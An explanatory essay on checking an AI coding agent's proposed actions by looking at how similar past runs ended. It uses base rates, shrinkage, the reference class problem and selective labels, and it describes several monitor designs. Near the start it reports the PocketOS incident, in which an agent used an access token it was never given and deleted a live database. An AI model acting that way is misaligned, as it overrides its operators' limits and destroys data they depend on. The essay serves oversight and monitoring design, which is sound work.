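# Judging an AI agent's plan by how similar past runs ended

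## The proposal and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It reads a request, issues a command, reads the result and issues the next command until it finishes the task or gives up. Some commands can delete files, spend money or change systems that other people depend on, so the people who deploy agents often check a proposed action before it is executed. The check may be a person clicking "approve" or a *monitor*. A monitor is an automated system, usually a second language model, that reviews the agent's plan or its work so far and scores, flags or blocks it. The *overseer* is the person or organisation that acts on what monitors report.

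A check of this kind normally judges a plan by its content. But an organisation that runs agents every day also builds up a record of how past runs ended. The proposal is to find those that resemble the present run and use their outcomes to help decide whether the plan goes ahead.

### One plan, two ways to judge it

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to speed up its checkout page. After an hour's work, the agent proposes to drop a column from the customers table in the live database, which handles real orders. It has found no code that reads the column. The overseer can allow the change, refuse it, or look closer, which will take some of an engineer's time.

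The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of AI incidents, describes a much worse case. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and called the deletion command directly. Nobody had told it to delete a database. Unlike at the shop, no overseer could stop the command before it took effect.

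In a *merits review*, the overseer judges the plan by examining the plan itself. If an agent asked to speed up a page plans to drop a database column, the overseer checks whether the request covers that, whether a nightly report outside the main codebase could still read the column, and whether there is a fresh backup. Automated monitors make similar checks. The prompt in *StepGuard* (2026) instructs a model to mark an action unsafe if, among other things, it exceeds the authorised scope or relies on untrusted information. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a supervising model receives the task, the tools, the steps so far and the pending command before every irreversible action, and either lets the agent proceed or substitutes one action of its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor in commercial use that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.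 Its designers remove the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action. All three designs use evidence from the current run and its setting, and make no use of how other runs ended.

A plan like the shop's would probably go to a human for review even where a monitor handles most actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates deleting rows from a production database 7 on a 0–10 scale of harm, and still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

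With an *outside view*, the overseer sets most of these details aside and looks at how similar past runs ended. If an agent plans to drop a column from a live database, the overseer checks how many past runs that did this ended in an outage, a rollback or lost data. The overseer doesn't need to work out how this particular change might go wrong. A sensible overseer would treat a rate of one in ten differently from one in five hundred, even if the plan read equally well in both cases.

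The distinction comes from the psychology of forecasting. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, contrasted an "internal approach", in which a forecaster works through the parts of the specific problem, with an "external approach", which treats the problem as one of many. They argued that planners who neglect the external approach tend to underestimate time and cost. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, called the internal approach the "inside view" and traced over-optimistic forecasts to it.

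### What the record contains

A *trajectory*, or run, is the log of one agent's attempt at a task: the instructions, the agent's reasoning where the system records it, the tool calls, their results and the final state. An *outcome label* records how the run ended, such as success, failure, harm or rollback. It differs from a reviewer's verdict. If the shop's overseer approves the column drop and the billing job crashes that night, the verdict is "approved" but the outcome label is "harm".

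Outcome labels can change over time, as the PocketOS case shows. The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. According to Abdelwahab, Railway recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. Someone labelling that run on the first day might well have written "data loss", while someone labelling it a week later might have written "outage". Railway has since changed its system to let anyone undo a deletion for 48 hours, so the same command would now probably get a milder label.

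A *reference class* is the set of past runs that the overseer treats as similar to the current one, and a *base rate* is the share of that class that ended in a given way. The shop's plan belongs to many classes, including all changes to live databases, all column drops, and all column drops by this agent on this database. Each may have a different base rate. Kahneman and Tversky noticed this problem in forecasts of book sales, where the broadest class has the best statistics but may be too mixed to help a publisher much in predicting the sales of a particular book.

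### The design in five steps

1. *Log runs with their outcomes.* The log has to include the uneventful runs, and someone has to go back later to record what each one led to, since a dropped column may do no visible damage until the end of the month. A plan that the overseer refused has no outcome to record.
2. *Represent them.* Software converts each run, or the plan that opened it, into a form that a computer can compare. This is usually an embedding, sometimes with structured fields beside it (which tool, which environment, backup or no backup).
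3. *Retrieve similar runs.* When a new plan arrives, a search returns the stored runs closest to it.
4. *Summarise how they ended.* The summary might be a count, say 3 rollbacks among the 40 nearest runs, or a count weighted by closeness and severity.
5. *Combine the summary with the merits review.* The monitor might receive the count as part of its prompt, a formula might merge two risk estimates, or either alarm alone might send the plan to a person.

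An *embedding* is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a model produces from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With only two numbers per text, "drop an unused column" might become (0.9, 0.1), "restructure a table" (0.8, 0.2) and "write a press release" (0.1, 0.9). The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 0.99 for the two database tasks and 0.22 for the column drop and the press release. *Nearest-neighbour retrieval* ranks every stored run by this measure and returns the top few. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that scores proposed IT changes at the Royal Bank of Canada, gives "database schema migration" and "table restructuring" as a pair that such a search matches even though they have hardly a word in common. However, plans with similar meanings can carry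 different risks. Dropping a column in the live database is riskier than dropping it in a test copy, but the sentences describing the two actions are nearly identical.

The retrieval step is easy to get wrong because a stored run is complete, while a new plan is only a beginning. The search should therefore compare plans with plans and use only what was known beforehand. Arulpragasam and colleagues compare one change request with another and search only requests opened before the one under review.

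For the combining step, Kahneman and Tversky offered a rule that works for any estimated quantity. The forecaster starts with a judgment based on the particular case and moves it toward the average of the reference class, going further the less reliable such judgments have proved. Suppose a publisher's impression of a manuscript suggests 12,000 sales, similar books average 4,000, and the correlation between such impressions and actual sales is about 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. They presented the rule as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically. To apply it to agents, overseers would need to measure how well their merits reviews have predicted outcomes so far, and few are likely to have that figure.

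### Three uses of the record

The same stored runs can support three different checks, which are easy to confuse because each begins with a search for similar cases.

A base rate is the share of comparable past runs that ended badly. Estimating it requires outcome labels on a fair number of those runs, including ones that ended well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for structured databases of agent failures, modeled on aviation's safety reporting system. These would be valuable, but a database of failures alone cannot supply a base rate, because it doesn't count the runs without failures. Base rates are unreliable when the labels are wrong or the reference class is a poor match for the plan being judged.

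With *precedents*, a monitor receives a handful of past cases, often with the decision a reviewer recorded for each, to show how similar cases were judged. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge of this kind. A language model describes each logged interaction by its scenario, type of risk and behaviour. The system selects a representative subset, and the model writes reasoning that links each selected case to the safe or unsafe label human annotators gave it. To evaluate a new interaction, the system adds the most similar worked cases to the judge's prompt. This method needs far fewer cases than a base rate does, but they have to be well judged. AgentAuditor's human labels are verdicts on finished runs, so a precedent can pass on a reviewer's mistake even if everyone later learned how the run turned out. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*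 (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much such a mistake could matter. The researchers switched the recorded decision on three near-identical past cases from "deny" to "approve" and left the facts unchanged. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approvals of borderline refund, warranty and claim requests rose by 39 percentage points.

An *anomaly baseline* is a model of ordinary runs that software uses to measure how unusual a new run is. It doesn't need outcome labels, provided that most of the runs used to build it were ordinary. Because it measures only unusualness, it will miss a harmful action that looks routine and flag a harmless one that is new. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists anomaly scores among the signals whose ability to predict agent failures is still an open question.

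In the shop's case, the three could easily conflict. Column drops may rarely have ended badly, which gives a low base rate. Past reviewers may still have refused every drop that came without a fresh backup, which sets a precedent for refusal. If agents at this shop drop columns every week, the anomaly score will be low. An overseer who sees only one merged number would not know which of the three had the most effect on it.

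### The closest existing test and how to read its numbers

No published study seems to have tested the full design on AI agents by comparing a monitor that judges plans on their merits alone with one that also receives the outcomes of retrieved runs. The evidence comes from studies of parts of the design. For example, *Divergent Paths* (2026) predicts whether a run will succeed from its distance to a few past examples, but it uses the prediction to stop unpromising runs early and save computing, whereas an overseer would use it to decide whether to approve a plan.

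SENTRY comes closest, though its plans are change requests written by a bank's staff. For each request, SENTRY retrieves the 100 most similar earlier ones and adds up points for those that caused incidents, with more points for closer matches and more serious incidents. A statistical model combines this sum with 27 other facts about the change, such as how many applications depend on the system concerned. Arulpragasam and colleagues ruled out having a language model review the plan because it could score the same request differently on different days, which a bank's auditors would not accept.

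They tested the model on 203 past changes:

| | Flagged as risky | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caused a major incident | 22 | 13 |
| Did not | 18 | 150 |

The model caught 63% of the changes that caused major incidents (22 of 35), while the questionnaire the bank had been using caught about 20%. The published results don't show how much of this gain came from the past cases, because the team reports no figures for the same model without the retrieval score. The team ranked that score fourth among the inputs the model relied on most, at 4.9%, well behind whether the request was a "standard" type of change (15.3%).

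The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, here 18 of 168, or 11%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 22 of 40, or 55%. Precision depends heavily on how common bad cases are, and the team deliberately made them common in its data. If one change in a hundred caused a major incident, the same detection and false positive rates would produce about 63 correct flags and 1,060 false ones over 10,000 changes, a precision below 6%. The true share at the bank is probably lower than one in a hundred, because the team found only about 183 such changes in five and a half years, and large financial institutions process hundreds of thousands of requests a year.

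*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated monitor gives each of 50 plans a 10% chance of harm, about five should end in harm. People are often poorly calibrated. In studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time typically missed it more than a quarter of the time.

*AUROC* measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two bad runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good runs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Halving every score would change the calibration but not the AUROC. SENTRY's AUROC is 0.87.

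A predictor of agent failure can reach a high AUROC just by learning which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor reached 0.841 on a standard set of software tasks using only properties of the task, before the agent had done anything. *Within-task AUROC* compares only runs of the same task by the same agent, so differences in task difficulty cannot raise the score. It better measures whether a monitor can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

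None of these figures shows whether acting on an alarm helps. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) analysed monitors that restart an agent when they predict failure. With accuracy fixed at 90%, the effect on the success rate ranged from a loss of five percentage points to a gain of 35, depending entirely on how likely the new attempt was to succeed.

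## Statistical theory: what similar past runs can tell an overseer

The simplest way to turn similar past runs into a number is to take a weighted average of how they ended. Each past run i gets a weight wᵢ, which is larger the more the run resembles the new plan, and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the run ended badly and 0 if it didn't. The estimated risk of the new plan is

(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

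Suppose the online shop's overseer finds four past runs with weights of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the run with weight 0.8 ended in a rollback. The estimated chance of a rollback is 0.8 / 2.5, or 32%, whereas a plain count would give 25%. If every weight is 1 or 0, the formula gives the base rate of a reference class, so choosing a class is a special case of choosing weights.

### Narrow and broad classes

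The overseer has to decide how quickly the weights should fall as runs become less similar. If they fall quickly, only a few close matches count, and the estimate is noisy. If they fall slowly, many runs count, but some of them carry a different risk from the plan's, and the estimate is biased. Suppose the true risk of the shop's column drop is 12%, which nobody at the shop can know:

| Reference class | Runs | True rate in the class | Bias | Noise | Typical error |
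| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly identical column drops | 10 | 12% | 0 points | 10.3 points | 10.3 points |
| Similar changes to live databases | 40 | 14% | 2 points | 5.5 points | 5.8 points |
| All runs in the log | 4,000 | 5% | 7 points | 0.3 points | 7.0 points |

Bias here is the gap between the class's true rate and the plan's. Noise is the standard error, the typical gap between a class's observed share and its true rate. The typical error is the square root of bias squared plus noise squared.

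With only ten runs and a true rate of 12%, there is a 28% chance that the overseer would see no bad endings. The whole log gives a precise estimate of the wrong rate, and more runs of the same mixture would not reduce its seven-point bias. The middle class has the smallest error here, but only because the log is short. With a hundred times as many runs in each class, the narrowest class would have an error of about one point, while the middle class would still be off by about two.

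Uneven weights add to the noise. The formula (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) is a standard measure of how many equally weighted runs would be as informative as a weighted set. It gives 3.2 for the four runs above. A hundred retrieved runs may be only as informative as five if five of them carry nearly all the weight.

### Case-based decision theory

Economists have a formal theory of decisions that rest on remembered cases. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed a rule that values each possible act by its results in similar past problems:

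U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r)

Here p is the present problem. The sum runs over the remembered cases in which someone faced a problem q, chose act a and got result r. The function s measures how similar p and q are, and u measures how good r was.

The rule doesn't divide by the sum of the weights, so it produces a total, while the estimate above produces an average. SENTRY's retrieval score is also a total. The difference matters when people have tried some acts much more often than others. Suppose the shop has dropped columns immediately in 100 similar cases, with an average value of 0.2, and has hidden the column for a month before deleting it in 10 similar cases, with an average value of 0.9. If all the similarities equal 1, the totals are 20 and 9, so the rule scores the immediate drop higher even though the slower method has worked better on average.

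An act that nobody has tried has a total of zero, so zero is a kind of pass mark. *Case-Based Optimization*, a later paper on the theory, describes a decision maker who, once some act reaches this "aspiration level", chooses only among acts that reach it. An overseer who worked this way could approve a mediocre procedure for years, and the log would never contain evidence of a better one.

The original theory also ranks each act by its own past performance. Agents rarely propose exactly the same plan twice, so an overseer would need something closer to a later extension of the theory. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) also counts how similar acts performed.

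The theory supports the outside view by showing that a person can decide consistently from past cases, but it doesn't show that the resulting predictions are accurate. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) proved that if someone's preferences meet certain consistency requirements, that person acts as if maximising a similarity-weighted sum of utilities. An observer could in principle work out both the similarity function and the utility function from those preferences. But the similarity function describes only what the decision maker treats as similar. An overseer who grouped plans by the length of their file names might meet every requirement and still be unable to predict how a plan will end. Accurate prediction also requires testing the similarity weights against the outcomes of runs.

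### Combining the record with a merits review

Suppose 6 of the shop's 40 similar runs ended in a rollback, which is 15%, while the rate across all its runs is 5%. Forty runs are few enough that some of this difference may be luck. *Shrinkage* corrects for that by pulling the estimate for the class toward the overall rate. If the overseer gives the overall rate the weight of 20 runs, the effect is to add 20 imaginary runs with one rollback among them:

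(6 + 1) / (40 + 20) = 7/60, or about 12%

The weight of 20 reflects an assumption about how much kinds of plan differ. In the usual model (a beta distribution), it means that the true rates for different kinds of plan scatter around 5% with a standard deviation of almost five percentage points. If the standard deviation were only 1.5 points, the right weight would be about 200 and the estimate would fall to 16/240, or 7%. An organisation with a long log can measure the scatter, but one with a short log has to partly guess it, and that guess can nearly halve the estimate.

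An overseer could also use a merits monitor that catches 70% of bad plans and flags 10% of good ones. Out of 600 plans like this one, about 70 would be bad and 530 good. The monitor would flag 49 of the bad plans and 53 of the good ones, so a flagged plan has a 48% chance (49 in 102) of being bad. Of the 498 plans it would pass, 21 are bad, or 4%. Bayes' rule gives the same result using odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by 0.7/0.1 = 7, and no flag multiplies them by 0.3/0.9, or one third.

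An overseer with the same monitor who knows only the overall rate of 5% would put the risk at 27% after a flag and 1.7% without one. If a closer look costs $100 of an engineer's time and always catches a bad plan, while a rollback costs $4,000, then looking closer is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 2.5%. Both this overseer and one with the record would examine the plan if it were flagged. Only the one with the record would examine it without a flag, because the record puts the risk at 4%. In this example, the record is useful mainly for plans the monitor doesn't flag.

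The 4% is uncertain, though. Even after shrinkage, a 95% range for the rate in the class runs from about 5% to 21%. With those rates, the same calculation gives an unflagged plan a risk between just under 2% and about 8%, and the threshold falls within that range.

The calculation also assumes that, among bad plans and separately among good ones, the chance of a flag does not depend on the features that put a plan in its reference class. Merits monitors will probably violate this independence assumption often. When a plan contains the words "live database", a monitor may flag it for the same reason that its class has a high rollback rate. Suppose that among column drops a monitor catches 90% of the bad plans but also flags 60% of the good ones. A flag then multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by only 1.5, which raises the risk from 12% to 17% rather than to 48%.

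The overseer can also underestimate the risk. If bad column drops mostly break reports outside the codebase, which the monitor can't access, it might catch 20% of the bad drops and flag 5% of the good ones. A plan without a flag would then have a 10% risk, more than double what the overseer calculated.

The obvious fix is to measure the monitor's error rates inside the reference class, but the class contains only six bad runs. If the monitor caught four of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere between about 22% and 96%. Fitting one statistical model to both signals, as SENTRY did with its 28 inputs, avoids the assumption but also needs many labelled cases. If the monitor's prompt already included the base rate, its verdict partly reflects that rate, so multiplying the two counts the base rate twice.

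### The reference class problem

A plan belongs to many classes, which is an old difficulty. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated it with the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Fifty-year-old Englishmen and people with tuberculosis have different survival rates. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, later named this the reference class problem.

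Suppose the shop does have a fresh backup, and the agent that proposes the drop is a version it installed last month. Its 40 similar runs divide like this:

| | Runs | Rollbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh backup, new version | 3 | 0 |
| Fresh backup, older version | 22 | 1 |
| No fresh backup, new version | 9 | 4 |
| No fresh backup, older version | 6 | 1 |

Of the 25 runs with a fresh backup, 1 ended in a rollback, or 4%. Of the 12 runs by the new version, 4 did, or 33%. Three runs share both features and none ended in a rollback, but that is far too few to rely on. The overseer could use the same log to defend an estimate of 4%, 15% or 33%, depending on which runs they count as similar.

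The reference class problem remains even if the probability is treated as a degree of belief. Philosophers have usually seen the problem as a flaw in the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the other main interpretations, including the subjectivist one, face variants of it.

Weighting past runs by similarity means the overseer no longer has to draw a boundary around one class. But someone still has to decide how much a shared backup status should count compared with a shared agent version, so the problem of choosing a class becomes one of choosing weights. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that the same problem arises in machine learning generally, because training a model amounts to finding groupings automatically, and several models may predict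 equally well while assigning different probabilities to the same person.

Weighting is still worthwhile, since an overseer can test the weights on past runs. A University of Kent blog post describes a related proposal from 2009, in which the legal scholar Edward Cheng suggested that courts compare reference classes using Akaike's information criterion. The score improves as a model fits the data better and worsens with each extra parameter. An overseer could use it to check whether splitting the log by agent version improves the predictions enough to justify the smaller classes.

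Roth and Tolbert go further and show that large numbers of predictions make the problem easier. Two risk models can both match the observed rates in every class anyone has checked and still disagree often. If we separate the cases where model A gives a clearly higher risk from those where model B does, at least one group must be fairly large. Within that group, the models' average predictions differ, so at least one model's average must differ from the observed rate. Correcting that model lowers its squared error, and because the error can't fall below zero, repeating this must eventually produce two models that rarely disagree.

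Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 labelled cases would bring two reasonably accurate models within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. Five points is a coarse margin for an overseer, who may need to distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% risk. By the same formula, agreement within one point on 99% of cases would take millions of labelled cases. Roth and Tolbert also say that the result doesn't settle the probability for a single individual. A company whose agents make thousands of routine changes a day could therefore use its log to improve its similarity weights, but for a single unusual database change, the choice of class still depends partly on judgment, and the overseer would benefit from comparing estimates from several defensible classes.

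### Harms that are rare or have never happened

The bad outcomes that matter most are often the rarest, and a record without harm is weaker evidence than it looks. If 1% of runs ended in harm, the chance of seeing 300 harmless runs in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So an overseer who has seen 300 runs and no harm can rule out, with 95% confidence, only harm rates above about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound on the harm rate after n harmless runs is 3/n. To show with the same confidence that a harm occurs less than once in 10,000 runs, the overseer needs about 30,000 harmless runs. The rule is too rough for small samples. For the shop's three harmless runs with a fresh backup and the new version, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 63%.

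These bounds assume the runs are independent tests. Three hundred nightly repeats of the same job, with the same database and backup script, are closer to one test than to three hundred.

Shrinkage always gives an estimate above zero, but that estimate may contain little information. If none of 300 runs caused harm and the overall rate of 5% is given the weight of 20 runs, the estimate is 1/320, or 0.3%. Halving that weight lowers the estimate to 0.16%, even though the data are the same, so the change comes entirely from the assumption.

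If a harm has never occurred, an overseer has no past examples of it to retrieve. Before the PocketOS deletion, a search of one company's log for agents that had wiped a live database would most likely have found nothing, while a search for agents that had read a configuration file would have returned thousands of uneventful runs. Overseers can get some help from *precursors*, which are more common events that can lead to a harm. In the PocketOS case, one precursor was the agent's use of an access token that nobody had given it for the task. An overseer might learn from a log that this happens in 1 run in 500, but not how often it leads to a deletion, because no such deletion has happened yet. A merits review doesn't depend on precedent in this way, because a reviewer who reads a command that deletes a database can see the danger the first time.

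### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

The loss of precision seen with SENTRY is far worse for rarer harms. Suppose 10 runs in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and flags 1% of harmless ones. Over a million runs, it will raise 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so an overseer who investigates an alert has less than a one in a thousand chance of finding a harmful run.

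Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through this problem for systems that look for break-ins to computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day. It suffers two attempted intrusions a day, each of which affects ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 are part of an attack. The share of alarms that are real then depends mostly on the false alarm rate:

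| Intrusive records detected | False alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

In Axelsson's example, missing almost a third of the intrusions lowers the share of alarms that are real by only eight percentage points, while a hundredfold rise in false alarms makes the alarm almost worthless. Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he drew on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. The arithmetic holds for any detector, but the claim about operators is an extrapolation, and an automated second reviewer would not get tired in the same way.

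The calculation treats every run as equally likely to be harmful, but the outside view can help identify riskier groups. Suppose past runs and precursors show that live-database changes are much riskier than other work, and that these changes make up 20,000 of the million runs but contain 8 of the 10 harmful ones. If the overseer uses the monitor only on these changes, the monitor raises about 7 true alerts and 200 false ones. One alert in 29 is then real, and a small team could handle the workload. However, the overseer misses about three harmful runs, compared with one if it monitored everything. The overseer would have to test whether a real log can be used to identify such a concentrated group, which is hardest for the rarest harms because there are so few cases to learn from.

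### Outcomes that earlier oversight hid

So far we have used the log to estimate how plans of a certain kind turn out, but it has no outcomes for refused plans. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies this gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. The released defendants are not a random sample, because judges try to release the safer ones.

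At the shop, suppose agents have proposed 100 column drops, 50 with a fresh backup and 50 without. If all were run, 2 of those with a backup and 15 of those without would end badly, so the true failure rate among proposals is 17%. Reviewers approve every drop that has a backup. They refuse 40 of the others and allow 10 because an engineer knows that nobody uses those tables. None of the 10 goes wrong. The log now holds 60 outcomes with 2 failures, a rate of 3%. The engineer's knowledge made the 10 drops without a backup safe, but the log has no field for it, so a model trained on the log could treat a missing backup as a sign of safety.

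The 3% figure is right if the shop keeps its reviewers and adds the outside view as a second check, because it describes the plans that reach that check. It is badly wrong if the shop replaces the reviewers with the record, because the shop would then also be applying it to plans the reviewers used to stop. A shop may be tempted to do this because a low rate of harm looks like evidence that the reviewers are unnecessary.

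Tests of a new monitor have the same flaw. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty as having evaluation data that come from the decision system one hopes to improve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misstated how accurate credit models were for everyone who applied. Monitors that replace an agent's action with one of their own, as ReplayRCA's does, create another version of the problem, because the log then records the outcome of a plan the agent never proposed.

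The most direct remedy is to choose some of the refused cases at random and find out what would have happened. In *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor that needs little compute and decides which actions a more compute-intensive model carries out. They note that the predictor censors the data it learns from, and they recommend exploration or random audits at a known rate. The shop can't safely allow dangerous changes to its live database, but it could run a random 10 of the 40 refused drops on a copy. If 4 fail, each stands for four refused plans, so the estimate is 16 failures among the 40. Adding the 2 known failures gives an estimate of 18% for all 100 proposals, close to the true 17%. The general method, *inverse-probability weighting*, weights each audited case by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

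It matters that the engineers choose which refused plans to test at random. If they test the 10 that look most promising and find one failure, treating those 10 as typical would give an estimate of 6%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves a similar result for human audits of automated scores. When the scores determine which cases are audited, an estimate that ignores this can stay wrong however many audits there are. Weighting the audited cases to account for their chance of selection corrects the error. Tests on a copy of the database will also miss some harms that depend on customers, because the copy has none.

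Differences between reviewers are an easier source of evidence. Contraction, a method developed by Lakkaraju and colleagues, relies on some decision makers being more lenient than others. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied similar reasoning to records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City. Which judge hears a case there depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges' releases therefore reveal outcomes for people whom strict judges would have jailed. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter ones jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. They could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an extra 6.3% of defendants, chosen in order of an algorithm's predicted risk.

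An organisation with several human reviewers on a rota could copy this design. A single automated monitor with a fixed threshold holds every similar plan to the same standard, so an organisation that relies on one would have to introduce variation, for instance by moving the threshold up or down at random within a range it considers safe.

Other methods fill in the missing outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues also assigned jailed defendants the outcomes of released defendants with similar records, which works only if judges saw little of importance that the records lack. This would fail at the shop, because the engineer's knowledge matters and isn't in the records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using cases on which experts consistently agree to make up for some of the missing outcomes. An overseer might likewise record "harm" for any plan that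 every reviewer would refuse. This is a sensible default, but it records the reviewers' opinions as outcomes, which makes the outside view less independent of the merits review.

An overseer who can do none of this can still calculate a range. Without assumptions about how the 40 refused drops would have ended, the overseer can conclude only that between 2 and 42 of the 100 proposals would have ended badly. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, narrow such ranges by assuming a limit on how much hidden cases differ from observed ones. The limit can come from a substitute outcome, such as whether a rejected borrower defaulted on another loan, or from cases being assigned to decision makers effectively at random. In data from an Australian bank, an analysis that ignored hidden factors suggested that a credit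 score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The researchers calculated how strong hidden factors would have to be for that difference to disappear.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) sets the limit on the odds of harm. Suppose the shop assumes that these odds are at most five times as high for refused drops as for approved ones. Then at most 15% of the refused drops would go wrong, and the rate for all 100 proposals would be at most 8%. The true rate in this example is 17%, because the real ratio of the odds is about 17. The range is therefore reliable only if the limit is, and the overseer has to justify the limit with outside knowledge. More data of the same kind won't help. In one of Mansouri's examples, two predictors look identical on the observed quarter of a population, but either could have a far lower tail risk (the average loss among the worst cases) than the other,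 depending on the hidden outcomes.

Recovering the hidden outcomes that matter most does help. In a test on loan records with known repayments, Mansouri hid some of the outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them, starting with those that would reduce the uncertainty most. This removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity about large losses, compared with 16% when the recovered cases were chosen at random. A refused plan has no outcome to recover, so the method is better suited to approved runs that nobody followed up, such as one that dropped a column and might have broken the month-end accounts.

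## Experiments with people who were shown base rates or similar cases

A good estimate from the log is useful only if it helps the person who receives it make better decisions. Researchers have studied this for decades with people who forecast deadlines, costs, conflicts and diagnoses. Statistics about similar cases often shift judgments in a sensible direction, but they improve accuracy less reliably.

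### The planning fallacy

The *planning fallacy* is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross studied it in undergraduates in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). Students finishing an honours thesis expected to need 34 more days on average, but took 56. Even when they assumed that everything would go as poorly as it could, they forecast an average of 49 days. In another study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about their plans for the work, and only 7% were about past experience.

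The researchers then tested whether past experience would help. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. A control group only made a prediction. A second group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they kept to their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible account of how that could happen.

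| | Control | Recalled the past | Connected it to the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average size of error, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Recalling the past made no significant difference. Connecting it to the task removed the optimism, but the errors were just as large because more students finished earlier than they predicted. The predictions also weren't significantly better at separating early finishers from late ones. In the terms used for monitors, the exercise improved something like calibration but didn't significantly improve ranking. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from thinking about the past, because the third group also wrote a pessimistic story, and no group wrote such a story without thinking about the past.

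In the next experiment, people predicted when somebody else would finish, which is closer to an overseer's task. Each of 123 observers learned one control student's deadline and prediction. Some also saw the student's thoughts and plans, some saw how early the student remembered finishing similar work, and some saw both. The first condition resembles a merits review, the second an outside view, and the third a combination of the two.

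About 70% of the observers who had the record mentioned the student's past when explaining their forecasts, compared with 2% of the students themselves. But the average error was 2.8 days for observers given the plans, 2.7 for those given the record and 2.6 for those given both, and these differences are too small to mean much. The observers expected the work to take 8.5 days on average, but it took 6.8.

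The record didn't help, partly because it was misleading. Students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished this assignment roughly three to five days early. Buehler and colleagues could not explain the difference. An observer who relied entirely on the remembered pattern would have been much too pessimistic.

### Analogies supplied by experts

People who look for similar cases without help tend to use very few of them. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a film studio head who was asked how many comparable films he typically used to forecast revenue. He answered one, and said the most he had ever used was two.

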